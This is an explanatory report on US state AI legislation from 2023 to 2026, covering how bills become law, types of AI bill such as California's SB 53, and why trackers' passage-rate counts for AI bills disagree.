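# Which State AI Bills Become Law, and What That Means for the Order of AI Safety Rules

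## What are the kinds of AI bill, and how does a bill become state law?

State legislatures write most of the law on artificial intelligence in the United States. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage*, which lists AI statutes from 2023 to 2025 that affect private companies, includes only one federal act. In 2025 alone, legislators in all 50 states introduced 1,208 AI-related bills, according to a broad count in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a tracking page from MultiState, a firm that follows state politics for its clients. Some of these bills would require a company to tell customers that they are chatting with a machine. Others deal with models that might help someone build a biological weapon. People who want strong rules against dangers that serious disagree about whether modest laws help or hinder that goal, and it is hard to follow their disagreement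 without knowing how statehouses work and what the bills contain.

### From introduction to effective date

A bill begins when a legislator files it in one of the state's two chambers (Nebraska has only one). The chamber's leaders then send it to a committee. According to the Washington State Legislature's *How a bill becomes a law*, the committee can pass the bill with or without changes, write a new version, reject it or take no action. MultiState observes that most state bills die without losing a vote, often because they miss a deadline. The best-known deadline is the *crossover* date, by which a bill must have passed the chamber where it started.

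In Washington, a rules committee picks which of the surviving bills the full chamber will take up. Members can amend a bill at its second reading, and they take the final vote at its third. A bill that passes then goes through the same steps in the other chamber. If that chamber changes the text, the first chamber has to agree to the changes, or members of both meet in a *conference committee* to work out a common version. The governor can then sign or veto the bill, and in Washington two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto. If the governor does nothing, the bill usually becomes law, but eleven states have a *pocket veto*, under which a bill dies if the governor does not act on it after the legislature adjourns.

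California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) went from introduction to signature in under nine months. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), it entered the Senate on 7 January 2025. In April the Senate Appropriations Committee put it on the suspense file, a holding list for bills that cost the state money, and released it a month later with amendments. The full Senate passed it 37–0 on 28 May. Three Assembly committees worked on it over the summer, the Assembly passed it 59–7 on 12 September, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 29–8. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September.

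The second Senate vote was closer than the first and was on a different version of the bill. In July, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had proposed new transparency requirements for the companies that build the most advanced models. The July text also called for independent audits from 2030. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 11 September, lists thirteen later changes that answered opponents' concerns. One removed the audits, and another cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. According to the analysis, the new text was printed so late that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. A bill's number is therefore a poor guide to its content, and a vote or an endorsement applies only to the version current at the time. Legislators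 can even replace the whole text and keep the number, which the *Glossary of Legislative Terms* from Virginia's Legislative Information System calls an "amendment in the nature of a substitute".

A bill that has passed both chambers is not yet enacted. *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) described the state's SB 315 in June 2026, when it had passed the legislature and was waiting for Governor JB Pritzker. It became law when he signed it on 6 July, as *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reported. However, *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a survey for the Future of Privacy Forum, counts a bill as enacted once both chambers have passed it.

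A law may take effect months after it is signed. In most states, a new law takes effect 60 or 90 days after enactment or after the session ends, according to *Tracking key legislative protocol issues*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, but a bill can set its own date. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). When the Future of Privacy Forum compiled its list, Colorado's 2024 AI act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, which gave opponents about two years to seek changes before the duties applied.

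Whether an unfinished bill has failed depends partly on the legislative calendar. Most legislatures run two-year sessions that begin in odd-numbered years, though Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota meet only in odd-numbered years. Where the rules allow *carryover*, a bill left unfinished in the first year can still pass in the second. MultiState found that 23 of the 44 states entering a second year in 2026 allowed carryover; in the other 21, sponsors had to reintroduce their bills. California allows it only if the bill passed its first chamber by 31 January of the second year, according to the California Globe.

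Sponsors also file *companion bills*, which are identical texts in both chambers, so that both chambers can work on a proposal at the same time. Barnes points out on the tracking site BillTrack50 that if one bill fails, the other can still pass. New York's proposed liability rules for chatbots, for example, were filed as both S 5668 and A 6767, so a count of bills rather than proposals includes them twice.

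### Four kinds of bill

A *disclosure bill* mainly requires someone to give information to someone else. For example, according to Gluck and colleagues' summary, Maine's LD 1727 (2025) forbids using a chatbot in a way that could make a reasonable consumer believe they are talking to a person, unless the business gives a clear and conspicuous notice.

A *sectoral bill* covers one field or one use of AI. Illinois's HB 1806, also from 2025, applies to therapy. It allows licensed professionals to use AI for certain purposes, but not to make therapeutic decisions or interact directly with clients.

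A *high-risk AI bill* sets duties across fields for AI that plays a part in consequential decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a flat. "High-risk" refers to the stakes for the individual, not to the risk of disasters. The main example is Colorado's 2024 act, SB 205. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill, HB 2094, in 2025, but the governor vetoed it. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by algorithm, assess the system's impact, and give people an explanation and a right of appeal when a decision went against them.

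A *frontier-risk bill* addresses catastrophic harm from the most capable models. SB 53, for example, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing such risks and to report serious incidents. MultiState (2025) distinguishes *deployers*, the businesses that use an AI tool to deal with customers, from *developers* such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which build the underlying models. Unlike most AI bills, SB 53 regulates the developers.

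### Frontier models, catastrophic risk and preemption

In ordinary usage, a frontier model is one of the most advanced AI models of its time, so which models count changes with every major release (Sexton, 2026, *What Are Frontier AI Models?*). A statute needs a definition based on something a company can measure, so legislators have mostly chosen *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out while training the model. Sexton compares this to roughly the number of times the beads move on an abacus.

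SB 53 sets its computing threshold at 10^26 operations, which would take a machine performing a billion billion operations per second a little over three years. The text of the act, archived online as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run toward this total. It places the heavier duties only on a *large frontier developer*, one with revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The European Union's AI Act sets its corresponding threshold at 10^25, a tenth of California's.

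A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate at identifying the most advanced models over time. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 operations, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Most of those 200 will be well behind the frontier by then. A fixed threshold can also miss capable models, because better training methods can give a model below it abilities that once took far more compute. The European AI Office can designate such a model as risky itself, but California's Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition once a year, which the legislature must then act on.

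It is also hard to verify how many models exceed the compute threshold, because some developers do not disclose how much compute they used. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, found only three in Epoch's data as of May 2026. That is well below the projection, but undisclosed compute may explain part of the gap.

*Catastrophic risk* also has a statutory meaning. Under SB 53 it is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things:

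- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

The act excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information that was already publicly available in much the same form. Its definition also does not cover a biased hiring tool or a chatbot that encourages one user to harm himself. The other kinds of bill deal with those harms.

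*Preemption* is when a higher government's law overrides a lower government's. SB 53 preempts local law by barring California cities and counties from adding their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Congress could likewise preempt California's law, and in 2025 it considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws before dropping it. Even without preemption, California can choose to defer to federal rules on incident reporting. Under SB 53, if those rules are at least as strict as the state's, California's Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow them instead.

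### Sorting bills by harm and by instrument

The four kinds are convenient labels, but they overlap, and the overlap causes the most trouble with SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine called it a "disclosure law", while Gluck and colleagues listed it under both frontier models and liability and accountability. All of these labels are defensible. A lawyer advising a developer cares about what the company must do, which is mostly to publish and report, while someone worried about biological weapons cares about the danger the act addresses. But the overlap makes the kinds harder to compare, because SB 53's passage is evidence either that disclosure bills pass easily or that bills on catastrophic risk can get through a legislature, depending on which label is used.

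It is better to record the harm a bill targets separately from its instrument, meaning what it makes people do or stop doing. Most AI bills use at least one of five instruments: a notice to users, a published safety plan, an audit by an outside body, a prohibition, and liability for damage.

| Bill | Harm it aims at | Main instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Maine LD 1727 | Users mistaking a chatbot for a person | Notice |
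| Nevada AB 406 | Unsafe mental health care | Prohibition on offering AI as a provider of care |
| New York S 1169 | Discrimination in consequential decisions | Audit before use |
| California AB 316 | Any injury involving AI | Liability: "the AI did it autonomously" is no defence |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophe | Published safety plan |
| Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophe | Yearly third-party audit, on top of a published plan |
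| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Catastrophe | Prohibition on releasing certain models, on top of a published plan |

SB 53 falls with the Illinois and New York bills in the middle column, but closer to Maine's chatbot notice in the right-hand column. Some bills don't fit even this scheme because they combine many instruments. One is SB 1047, the stronger bill that Wiener carried in 2024 and Newsom vetoed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* describes audits starting in 2028, protection for whistleblowers, and a duty on operators of large computer clusters to know their customers and be able to shut down those customers' training runs.

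The last three rows cover the same harm but differ in how much they require of developers. The dispute over modest laws is about whether making developers publish their safety plans leads legislators to adopt audits, prohibitions and liability later, or takes the place of those stronger rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. SB 53 also leaves room for later laws, with a finding that more legislation may be needed if models from smaller companies become dangerous.

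On the other hand, a legislature that has passed one AI law may consider the subject closed. In his 2024 veto message, quoted by CSIS, Newsom warned that SB 1047 could give the public "a false sense of security" by regulating only the largest models. SB 1047 would have imposed much heavier requirements than a light bill does, but his worry applies at least as well to a light one. Political scientists call the effect of an existing law on the politics of the next one *policy feedback*, and they study both possibilities. The order of events doesn't show which occurred. Illinois enacted its audit requirement nine months after California enacted SB 53 without one, but it might have done so even if California had passed nothing.

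## How many state AI bills pass, and why do the counts disagree?

In 2025, between 9% and 21% of state AI bills became law, depending on the tracker. These figures are *passage rates*, the number of bills enacted divided by the number introduced. Trackers disagree about both numbers, mostly because they disagree about which bills to count. Some published rates are also calculated from counts that aren't comparable.

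### Totals for 2023, 2024 and 2025

BSA (2023), a trade association of business software companies, found just over 190 AI bills in 2023, of which 14 (7%) became law. About 15% passed at least one chamber, so roughly half of those did not become law. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* reports 99 laws from 634 bills (15.6%) in 2024 and 144 laws from 1,208 bills (11.9%) in 2025.

The apparent rise in the share of bills that passed from 2023 to 2024 is unreliable because it compares figures from two different trackers. For 2024, BSA counted 113 AI laws, according to Built In, while MultiState counted 99. The fall from 2024 to 2025 is more reliable because both figures come from MultiState. By its counts, laws grew by 45% and bills by 91%. But many of the 2025 bills could carry over and pass in 2026.

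Other counts for 2025 differ widely. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025), an article for the Consumer Federation of America, reported that governors had signed 219 of the 1,065 bills (about 21%) in a Vanderbilt AI Law Lab database. Winters and Weiland offered this as proof that very few AI bills become law, although it is the highest rate of any tracker here. The article also cites a much narrower list from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), on which 6 of 56 bills (about 11%) had passed. Gluck and colleagues reported that about 9% of 210 bills became law.

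Two university centres each give only one of the two numbers needed to calculate a passage rate. *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, by Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) at New York University, counts 159 AI laws but does not say how many bills were introduced. *Tracking AI Policy in the U.S. States*, from CAID at the University of Denver, counts 657 "core" AI bills introduced in 2025 but does not say how many were enacted.

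| Count for 2025 | Introduced | Enacted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt database, in Winters and Weiland, to 11 August | 1,065 | 219 | 21% |
| MultiState, full year | 1,208 | 144 | 12% |
| IAPP, in Winters and Weiland, to July | 56 | 6 | 11% |
| Gluck and colleagues, as published in October | 210 | 20 | 9.5% |
| Brennen and colleagues, full year | not given | 159 | none |
| CAID, "core" bills | 657 | not given | none |

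### What goes into a count

The trackers define an AI bill differently. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) counts laws on self-driving cars, facial recognition, study committees and budget items that encourage AI investment. Only 28 of its 144 laws for 2025 place specific duties on private developers or deployers. Gluck and colleagues left out criminal statutes and bills on elections, housing and public education, because these rarely bind AI companies. The IAPP list is narrower still, including only generally applicable bills that cover the private sector.

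A category with a narrow label can still contain many bills. CAID calls a bill "core" if AI is its primary subject and "adjacent" if AI is a tool within another field, such as health care. It found 328 core bills in 2023, far more than BSA did, even though BSA's definition included task forces and government inventories. Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn's *Six Years of Proposed AI Legislation Across the US States*, which used lists from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), found only 132 bills for the same year. CAID's announcement also mentions 3,502 "AI laws" confirmed by NCSL. Most of these must be bills, since Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn's paper found only 142 approvals in the six years to 2024.

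Budget bills also complicate the counts. A legislature has to pass its spending bills, so an AI provision inside one has a much better chance than the same provision alone. New York's S 3008, part of the state's 2025 budget, contained both safety rules for AI companions and a duty to disclose when an algorithm sets a personalised price. MultiState lists it as one law. A tracker that includes every bill mentioning AI will also include budgets that would have passed anyway. This may be why the Vanderbilt database had 219 laws by August while MultiState had only 136 in late November, from a similar number of bills. Winters and Weiland do not break down the 219, so this explanation is likely but unconfirmed.

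Some counts include resolutions, which often express an opinion or honour someone and do not change the law. Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn found 142 approvals among 888 proposals, but 15 of the 142 were "adopted", the usual word for resolutions, rather than enacted. Without those 15, the rate falls from 16% to 14%. However, a count that excludes all resolutions misses some policy. Delaware, for example, used a joint resolution to set up its regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme for testing AI agents.

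Companion bills lower the passage rate slightly. MultiState merges New York's paired bills in its list of laws but counts them separately as introductions, so a proposal that passes appears as one success out of two attempts. Quorum's *2025 State Legislative Trends Report* (2025) found 897 bills that mentioned AI in the first half of the year, 105 of them in New York. Even if every New York bill had a companion, merging the pairs would reduce the national total by only about 6% and raise a 12% rate to just under 13%. Other states file companion bills too, so the correction could be somewhat larger.

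Carrying bills over into a session's second year matters more. In Kansas, 129 of the 707 bills introduced in 2025 became law, or 18.2%, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Summary of Legislation 2025* (2025). By August 2026, 172 of the same bills had become law, or 24.3%, according to van Erven's *2026 State Session Recap Report* (2026), an analysis for the policy-tracking company FiscalNote. Session calendars can also put a law in an unexpected year. MultiState's list for 2025 includes two Virginia bills that the governor signed in 2024, because Virginia's two-year session began that year.

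The cut-off date has a similar effect within a single year. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that the New York University team had counted 121 AI laws by 1 July 2025 and 159 by the end of December. California accounts for part of the difference, because its governor signs many bills in September and October. Winters and Weiland treated the 846 bills unsigned on 11 August as failed, although bills such as SB 53, which the Assembly did not pass until September, were still pending.

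Some trackers publish only a count of laws or only a count of bills, and combining counts from different trackers doesn't give a meaningful passage rate. Dividing NYU's 159 laws by CAID's 657 core bills gives 24%, while dividing them by MultiState's 1,208 bills gives 13%, but each bill count leaves out some of the 159 laws. Published rates can also contain arithmetic errors. MultiState's November page gives 136 laws out of 1,136 bills as 10%, but the correct figure is 12%.

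### Correcting the Future of Privacy Forum's figures

The survey by Gluck and colleagues for the Future of Privacy Forum has the most detailed categories. About 9% of bills passed overall, which is lower than the rate in every large category: 15% for bills on particular uses of AI, 24% for bills on particular technologies, and 26% for bills on liability and accountability. This is only possible because the categories leave out some bills and count others twice.

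The 9% rate comes from dividing 20 laws by 210 bills, but the 210 include bills that deal only with government use of AI, and laws of that kind are left out of the 20. According to Gluck and colleagues' supplement, 76.2% of the bills, or 160, would put obligations on industry. If only those bills are counted, the rate is 20 of 160, or 12.5%.

The supplement also gives a rough idea of how many laws the 9% leaves out. It reports that Republicans sponsored 40.5% of enacted bills, a figure that includes government-use laws. That percentage is impossible with 20 bills, and the smallest total that produces it is 37, with 15 sponsored by Republicans. If the tracker held at least 37 enacted bills, then at least 18% of all the bills in it became law, twice the published figure.

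Another reason the category rates are too high is that the survey assigns each introduced bill to one category, based on its main focus, but lists a law under every category it touches. Utah's HB 452, on mental health chatbots, appears in all three. The lists contain 9, 10 and 8 laws, or 27 entries for 20 laws. These counts still don't quite match the published rates, which would require about 10, 11 and 10 laws.

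Then there are the governors. When Gluck and colleagues compiled the list, 11 of the 20 bills had a signature and nine had only passed both chambers, eight of them in California and one in New York. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues legislative update 10.13.25* (2025) records vetoes of three of the nine:

- SB 7, on automated decisions in employment;
- SB 11, which would have required a warning to users of tools that imitate real people;
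- AB 1064, which would have restricted companion chatbots for children.

The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Summary For 10/13/2025* (2025) confirms the veto of AB 1064, which the survey's text describes as enacted.

The other six became law. Newsom signed SB 53, SB 243 and AB 316, the last two on 13 October according to Steptoe. MultiState's November list of laws includes AB 489 and AB 853, and its year-end report adds New York's RAISE Act. That leaves 17 laws, which is 8.1% of the 210 bills, or 10.6% of the 160 that would bind industry.

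| Category | Bills introduced | Published rate | After vetoes, laws counted in every category they touch | After vetoes, each law counted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particular uses | 67 | 15% | 8 (12%) | 8 (12%) |
| Particular technologies | 47 | 24% | 8 (17%) | 7 (15%) |
| Liability and accountability | 38 | 26% | 8 (21%) | 2 (5%) |
| Miscellaneous | 8 | none | 0 | 0 |
| All bills that would bind industry | 160 | none | 17 (11%) | 17 (11%) |

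The last column counts each law once, under the first category the supplement gives it. This is a judgement, but it matches how the survey sorted the introduced bills. Liability drops from the most successful category to the least, because six of its eight laws were mainly about something else, such as health care or frontier models. The claim that liability bills pass unusually often therefore rests on double counting. The gap between uses and technologies also narrows to three points, a difference of one or two laws.

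Newsom vetoed three of the eight California bills, or 37.5%. In 2025 he vetoed 123 of the 917 bills he received, or 13.4%, according to CalMatters. With only eight bills, the difference could be due to chance. If each bill had independently faced a 13.4% chance of veto, three or more vetoes would occur about one time in twelve.

### Do AI bills do worse than other bills?

Published passage rates for all state bills vary as much as those for AI bills. MultiState puts the average below 15%. Excluding carried-over bills and most resolutions, Quorum counted 130,120 bills introduced between January and June 2025 and 15,951 enacted, or 12.3%. LexisNexis gives about 20% for each two-year period. *2025 State Sessions Recap* (Stowe and Xu, 2025), an earlier FiscalNote analysis, reported 28%.

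The 28% averages the states' individual rates, so a state with few bills counts as much as a state with many. Colorado enacted 539 of about 730 bills (74%), and New York enacted 2,301 of about 18,800 (12%). Those two rates average 43%, but only about 15% of the two states' combined bills became law. Stowe and Xu's national totals, nearly 29,000 laws from 135,500 bills, give a rate of 21%. Rates for AI bills also pool all the states, so 21% is the fairer comparison.

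Even 21% is probably too high. Stowe and Xu counted more than 3,200 enacted bills in Texas in 2025. Van Erven's later report for the same company gives 1,206 for that session, and Quorum has nearly the same number. The extra 2,000 were most likely resolutions. Something similar may explain why Ballotpedia (2025) had 17,160 enacted bills by mid-May, more than Quorum had at the end of June. Van Erven's figures for every state and the District of Columbia add up to about 19,800 laws from 122,600 bills, or 16%. Most of those bills had two years to pass, although a few legislatures were still in session.

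By these figures, AI bills pass slightly less often than the average bill. MultiState's rate for AI bills in the whole of 2025, 11.9%, is close to Quorum's 12.3% for all bills in half of the year. The all-bill rate would have risen by December, once governors in states such as California had acted, so there is probably a real gap of a few points, which is smaller than the gaps between trackers. Van Erven also found that no policy area had a passage rate far from the others in the 15 states that enacted the most bills. Rates ran from 20% for trade to 36% for agriculture, so digital bills, a group covering AI, privacy and online platforms, passed at least 20% of the time. That sample leaves out California, and an AI bill about hospitals counts as a health bill.

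The national average hides large differences between states. In Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn's data for 2019 to 2024, New York and California, the two states that introduced the most AI bills, approved 3 of 128 AI proposals (2%) and 8 of 82 (10%). Van Erven's rates for all recent bills in those states are 9% and 35%, so AI proposals did much worse than bills overall. In Illinois they did better, with 9 of 64 approved (14%) against 8% for all bills. The two datasets cover different years, and a bill carried over may appear twice in NCSL's annual lists, but differences this large are unlikely to come from the method alone.

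AI bills are a small share of state bills, though not as small as first reported. Winters and Weiland divided about 1,000 AI bills by nearly 250,000 total bills "in the last legislative year" to get 0.4%. But that total covers two years, as MultiState (2024) counted 246,405 bills in the 2023 and 2024 sessions combined. With Quorum's total for 2025, the share is about 0.8%.

### Rules for comparing kinds of bill

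Several rules for comparing one kind of AI bill with another follow from these problems:

- Take both numbers from the same tracker, for the same period and category, and show them next to the percentage.
- Record passage by both chambers separately from enactment, because it shows what legislators would accept even where a governor did not.
- Leave out resolutions that change no law, and say when an AI rule passed inside a budget.
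- Count each bill once when sorting by harm, and once again when sorting by instrument. If a law appears in two categories, it must appear in both among the introductions as well.
- Give plain counts for small categories. With eight bills, one veto moves the rate by more than twelve points.
- Where possible, compare AI bills with other bills from the same state and session, since ordinary passage rates run from about 1% in Minnesota to about 70% in Colorado.

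## Which kinds of AI bill passed most often from 2023 to 2025?

Bills against deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI) and bills on the government's own use of AI passed more often than most other kinds of AI bill. Bills that set general duties for high-risk AI rarely passed. Disclosure bills passed about as often as the average AI bill. Legislators filed only about seven frontier-risk bills in 2025, and two became law, so their passage rate is very uncertain.

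No single tracker covers all these kinds of bill. The largest counts come from MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025), which drew on 1,080 bills in August 2025. *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) sorts 386 bills from a Brookings Institution tracker into three broad themes. The University of Florida Public Utility Center's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* (2026) uses NCSL's list of bills but names only the states that passed the most laws in each theme, so adding up its figures gives only a minimum count for each theme.

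In *An Emergent Focus on Discrimination in Automated Decision Systems*, Rubenstein (2024) counted bills from 2024 for the magazine publisher and advocacy group Consumer Reports. In *AI Watermarking*, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) collected bills on marking or labelling AI-generated content. For 2023, BSA counted only 14 laws, too few to divide among so many kinds.

| Kind of bill | Became law | Rate | Source and period |
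|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 34 of 111 | 31% | Rubenstein, 2024 to 5 September |
| Deepfakes | 68 of 301 | 23% | MultiState, 2025 to August |
| Deepfakes and biometrics | at least 18 of 64 | 28% or more | University of Florida Public Utility Center, 2025 |
| "Responsible governance" | 44 of 114 | 39% | Denford and colleagues, 2025 to 20 October |
| Government use of AI | 13 of 64 | 20% | MultiState, 2025 to August |
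| Task forces and studies | 8 of 35 | 23% | Rubenstein, 2024 to 5 September |
| Chatbots | 4 of 9 | 44% | Gluck and colleagues, 2025, after vetoes |
| Child safety | at least 17 of 72 | 24% or more | University of Florida Public Utility Center, 2025 |
| Health | 5 of 21 | 24% | Gluck and colleagues, 2025, after vetoes |
| Health | 9 of 83 | 11% | MultiState, 2025 to August |
| Transparency and trust | about 23 of 148 | 15.5% | Denford and colleagues, 2025 to 20 October |
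| Transparency and labelling | at least 14 of 91 | 15% or more | University of Florida Public Utility Center, 2025 |
| Watermarking and labelling | 6 of 32 | 19% | Fábrega and colleagues, January 2022 to January 2025 |
| Consumer protection | at least 10 of 113 | 9% or more | University of Florida Public Utility Center, 2025 |
| High-risk AI | 2 of 20 | 10% | Rubenstein, 2024 to 5 September |
| High-risk AI | 2 of 28 | 7% | Gluck and colleagues, 2025, after vetoes |
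| Frontier-risk | 2 of 7 | 29% | Gluck and colleagues, 2025, after vetoes |

The bill counts in the four rows from Gluck and colleagues are reconstructed from percentages, because their supplement doesn't give counts for its finer categories. The smallest category, finance, is listed at 0.4%, which cannot be a share of 210 bills because a single bill would be 0.5%. The smallest total that fits every published percentage is 239, which means that some bills carry two labels. With that total, 2.9% for frontier models is seven bills, 3.8% for chatbots is nine and 11.7% for high-risk AI is 28. The numbers of laws come from the supplement's lists, minus the bills that Governor Newsom vetoed.

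### Deepfakes and the government's own use of AI

Deepfake bills considerably raise the overall passage rate for AI bills. By August 2025, governors had signed fewer than 11% of the 1,080 AI bills that MultiState counted, or at most 118, and 68 of those concerned deepfakes. The 779 bills on other subjects had therefore produced at most 50 laws (about 6%). In the full-year figures, about 8.5% of bills on other subjects became law (77 of roughly 907), compared with 11.9% of all AI bills.

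Most deepfake laws punish the person who makes or shares the fake, or let the victim sue. A few also apply to companies. Texas's SB 441, for example, requires websites and apps that host sexual deepfakes to remove them within 72 hours of a reasonable request. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, classifies 276 state laws from 2023 to 2025. It lists 26 laws on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, 29 on sexual images of adults and 30 on political deepfakes. Its total of 82 deepfake laws is probably too low, since MultiState counted 67 for 2025 and Rubenstein counted 34 for most of 2024, which already add up to 101.

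By contrast, *How different states are approaching AI* (Dawson, Desouza and colleagues, 2025) reported that none of the 53 bills on intimate images and child abuse material in the Brookings tracker had become law by 27 June 2025. MultiState had counted dozens of deepfake laws only weeks later, so the Brookings tracker probably missed some, perhaps because those laws amended criminal codes. This also casts doubt on Denford and colleagues' finding that bills to protect individuals passed least often of their three themes, since that theme appears to include bills on sexual images.

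Estimates of the passage rate for bills on the government's own use of AI depend on how broadly researchers defined the category. The 13 laws MultiState counted came from seven states. Texas passed the most, including laws that set up a division to help agencies adopt AI, required training for some state employees and ordered an inventory of the state's AI systems. Denford and colleagues found a 39% passage rate for a broader theme, which they suspect consists mostly of routine institution-building. Of the 114 bills in that theme, only six had failed by October 2025, and 64 were still active.

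That 39% may be too high. The Brookings tracker grew from 260 bills in June to 386 in October, but most legislatures had adjourned by August, so new bills are unlikely to explain the whole increase. The tracker listed 22 laws of all kinds in June and 44 in this theme alone by October. But data from Gluck and colleagues suggest a similar rate. Besides the 20 bills that would bind industry, at least 17 others in their tracker passed both chambers. Most of these were among the 50 bills that put no obligation on industry, which gives a rate of about a third.

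Laws that create task forces don't bind companies, but they determine who advises the legislature on later bills. The eight such laws that Rubenstein counted in 2024 created 129 seats. Legislators reserved 22 of these for industry, 13 for public interest groups and two for consumer representatives.

### What the laws of 2025 require

Most of the AI laws that states passed in 2025 impose no requirements on companies that build or use AI. MultiState divides the 144 laws it counted into four groups.

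| What the law does | Laws | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imposes no mandate | 27 | 19% | Mississippi SB 2426 sets up a task force |
| Binds only public bodies | 22 | 15% | California SB 524 makes police say when AI helped write a report |
| Restricts deepfakes | 67 | 47% | Texas SB 441 requires the removal of sexual deepfakes |
| Puts specific duties on private developers or deployers | 28 | 19% | Maine LD 1727 requires notice that a chatbot is not human |

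The 28 laws in the last row are 2% of all 1,208 bills, but this understates the passage rate for bills that would bind companies, because many of the 1,208 would not have done so. Gluck and colleagues found that about 30% of the bills on NCSL's list would put obligations on industry. If the same share applied to MultiState's list, about 364 of its bills would have bound companies, and the 28 that became law would be 8% of them. Of the other 844 or so bills, 116 became law, or 14%. These percentages are rough because they combine two trackers, but Gluck and colleagues' own data show a gap in the same direction, with 11% of bills that would bind industry passing, compared with about a third of the rest.

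The laws that bind companies are mostly narrow. Of the 26 such laws as of November 2025, MultiState classed 21 as limited to a particular product, profession or part of the economy. These 21 include five laws on deployers in health care, two on pricing algorithms, one on food delivery apps and one that stops public utilities from letting AI make the final decision to cut off service in an emergency. Four of the other five put broad duties on developers. The fifth, Utah's SB 332, only postponed the expiry of an existing disclosure law.

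### General duties and rules for one field

Few high-risk AI bills became law in either year for which counts exist. *U.S. State AI Legislation* (Rice, Francis and Lamont, 2024) describes rules on consequential decisions as the most common approach among state legislators in 2024. It found at least seven proposals that used the term "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and at least ten that referred to "automated decision" tools or technology. Of the six it names, only Colorado's SB 205 became law. Rubenstein counted 20 bills on bias in automated decisions and found one other that became law, Illinois's HB 3773, which covers only employment.

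The 7% in the table makes the 2025 record look stronger than it was. Gluck and colleagues reported that 19 high-risk bills never moved past introduction and five got further, but no new general framework became law. The two bills that passed amended existing statutes. Connecticut's SB 1295 added rights over automated decisions to the state's data privacy law, and Utah's SB 226 narrowed an older disclosure duty to high-risk conversations. MultiState likewise found that none of the year's algorithmic discrimination bills passed, including about a dozen with broad duties for deployers.

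The number of laws in a category can be misleading. Hayden lists 26 laws from 2023 to 2025 under high-risk decisions and algorithmic discrimination, and 25 under health care. But by his account, only three of the 26 give consumers general protection against discrimination by automated decisions. The category also includes limits on government facial recognition, AI translation of public services and a ban on using AI alone to refuse medical coverage.

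Limiting a bill to one field seems to have helped in some fields but not in others. Four of the nine chatbot bills became law, the highest rate in the table, and seven passed at least one chamber. One of the four laws was part of New York's budget, which had to pass anyway. Without it, the rate is three of eight, or 38%. Child safety bills also did well, with at least 17 of 72 becoming law.

Health bills passed at a rate of 24% in one tracker and 11% in another. The lower figure, from MultiState, covers a much larger set of bills, including those on insurers' decisions about whether treatment is necessary. Some health bills became law after legislators had removed their AI rules, including Arizona's HB 2175 and Connecticut's SB 10.

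Employment bills probably did worst, although Dawson and colleagues reported that six of 13 had become law by June 2025, the best rate of any subject they list. Other sources contradict that finding. Gluck and colleagues' percentages imply 23 employment bills, and the only one about employers' use of AI that passed both chambers was California's SB 7, which Newsom vetoed. One of their lists labels AB 316, on legal defences, as an employment bill, apparently by mistake. MultiState's list of 26 laws that bind companies includes none on hiring or managing staff.

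The consumer protection figure is harder to interpret because the category is broad. The University of Florida Public Utility Center applies the label to bills that use existing law on unfair or deceptive business practices. About a quarter of its 113 bills concerned housing and the rental market. Its list of states includes those with only one law, so ten may be close to the true total.

### Disclosure bills

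In the Brookings data, disclosure bills passed slightly less often than other AI bills, so disclosure does not appear to have been an easy way to get an AI law passed. Denford and colleagues report that 15.5% of the bills in their transparency theme became law, but they don't give the counts. Transparency was the largest of their three themes and governance was the smallest, with 114 of the 386 bills, so the only transparency counts that fit are 22 laws from 142 bills, 23 from 148 and 24 from 155. Adding the 44 governance laws gives an overall total of at least 66 laws from 386 bills, or 17%, even if no bill in the third theme passed.

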